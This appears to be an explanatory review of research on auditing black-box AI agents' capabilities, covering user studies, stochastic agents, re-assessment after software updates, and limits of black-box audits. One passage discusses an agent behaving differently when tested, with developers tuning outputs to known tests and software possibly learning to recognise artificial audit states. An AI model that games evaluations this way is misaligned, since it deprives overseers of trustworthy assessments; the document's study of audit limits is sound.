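Even a correct list of actions may not help a user much. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent's actions are five keystrokes, but a user would rather know whether the agent can defeat the monster. AAIR Lab (2025), which did this work, uses *functionality* for the low-level actions an agent can take and *capability* for what the agent can do with them by planning and learning.

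*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that takes recordings of an agent solving random tasks and translates each recorded state into the user's predicates. Every change from one abstract state to the next becomes a candidate capability, and the program merges candidates that differ only in the objects involved. It then works out the exact conditions for each capability by asking whether the agent can get from one given state to another, and the agent chooses the keystrokes itself. For example, one learned capability is that a player next to a living monster can defeat it and leave its cell empty.

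They prove that every capability on the list is achievable, provided the agent can move between any two states that share an abstract state. In the game, no predicate records which way the player is facing, but the player can turn around, so the condition still holds. The proof would fail for a kitchen robot whose vocabulary has no predicate for broken plates, because a state with an intact plate and one with a broken plate could share an abstract state, and the robot can't make the broken plate whole again.

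The list is certain to be complete only after infinitely many random recordings. For each of the four games, the researchers used the recorded solution of one random task. All the games took place on grids, and the agents used either a search algorithm or a handwritten policy.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants online and explained the rules of the game. Half then read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other half read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant saw five pairs of pictures and chose the sequence that would lead from the first to the second. After the researchers removed participants who failed a check question, 41 remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions. It also gave more correct answers, though the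 researchers report no significance test for accuracy.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the length of the answers. In the printed example, the keystroke group had to follow sequences of ten or more key presses, while the other group chose among short lists of capabilities. The study shows that people can use correct descriptions to follow what an agent could do. It didn't test whether they would notice an incorrect description, such as the mobile robot's rule that driving to the cupboard can turn off a light.

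In a second test, the 43 participants matched each of the six descriptions to a short summary. All of them got four right, but 16% took "pick up the key" to mean "break the key".

### Agents with random outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the method to actions whose results can vary. Its example is a café robot that picks up an item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. A fixed plan might fail after an unexpected outcome, so each query gives the agent a policy that covers every situation that might come up, and the agent runs it several times. The program first works out the preconditions and possible outcomes, then estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurred.

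The café robot, a simulated Fetch robot with eight degrees of freedom, is the only agent in these studies that acts in a continuous environment. Its state includes the exact position and orientation of every object. But the assessors took their predicates from the robot's own planning system, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when an outsider picks the vocabulary.

The other four agents were a warehouse robot, a driver, a first responder and an elevator controller, all with symbolic states. For each of the five, the program learned from one small problem with at most seven objects. The researchers compared the learned probabilities of outcomes with the real ones in larger problems, and the average difference was close to zero. An earlier program, which learns by having the agent pursue distant goals, needed at least 25 times as many samples to reach its own best accuracy.

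The average difference can be near zero even if the model omits a rare accident that, like the dropped vial, never appeared in the data. The program may collect as few as 50 runs of each of the café robot's capabilities, and omitting an accident with a 1% chance would raise the average by only 0.01. Verma and colleagues' proof that the model includes every possible outcome assumes that each one eventually appears.

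Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to AI systems such as foundation models in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*. Their program designs its own test tasks using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences and concentrates on the most promising. They also prove that the learned models are sound and complete and converge to the right answer.

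### After a software update

An audit describes the agent as it was when it was queried. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery until an update made it need a full one. A mission planner unaware of the change would send the rover on trips that fail.

New abilities show up in recordings of the updated agent, because it does things the old model rules out. Lost abilities are harder to spot, since the agent may avoid situations where an action no longer works. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent produce the shortest plans it can. If the old model predicts a shorter one, the program flags the first action where the two plans differ as possibly changed and queries only the slots that look affected.

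The tests covered six planning problems, with one recording of ten actions for each. When half of the slots had changed, the program needed 6.5 queries on average for Gripper, compared with 15 for an audit from scratch that reached the same accuracy. For Rovers, it needed 61 instead of 316.

Updating the old model takes fewer queries but can miss changes, because the program leaves a slot alone unless a recording conflicts with the old model. The updated model fits every recording and every response, but it can still be wrong about anything those ten actions didn't involve. When more than half of the slots had changed, the model was at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems. A full audit finds every change, so starting again seems the better choice whenever safety matters and a simulator is available. The original study's 370 queries for Rovers took about 5 milliseconds each, or less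 than two seconds total. On a physical robot that needs a minute per query, 316 queries would take more than five hours, and 61 would take about an hour.

### Whether the responses can be trusted

The robot doesn't have to describe its actions honestly, because the assessor sees what happens in the simulator. But the simulator has to be accurate, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in its design would carry over into the model. They also suggest that an agent with a reliable simulator of its own could answer the queries directly, in which case the result would be the agent's assessment of itself.

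An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's outputs on those cases without fixing its flaws. Generating new queries for each audit makes this harder. But many of these queries start from states that the assessor has set up artificially, so software could perhaps learn to recognise them.

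### What the agent can do and what it will do

Suppose two café robots have the same capabilities. One clears a plate when the customer has finished eating, and the other clears it as soon as the customer looks away. Both would give the same responses to every query, because the assessor decides what they should attempt. The learned model would correctly describe when each robot can pick up a plate, but not when it would choose to.

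Auditing a black-box agent requires someone to watch it make its own decisions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users specify a situation and shows them examples of the agent's behavior in it. Users have to think of the right situation, and the examples don't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

A complete capability model can still rule out some outcomes whatever the agent's goals are, just as model checking ruled out opening the locked door. But an agent may fail a query because its current policy doesn't take the required route, even though its actions would allow it to. This happened often with the game-playing agents that followed fixed policies. A household robot whose policy never takes it near the medicine cabinet could appear unable to open the cabinet, yet be able to open it under a new policy with the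 same actions.
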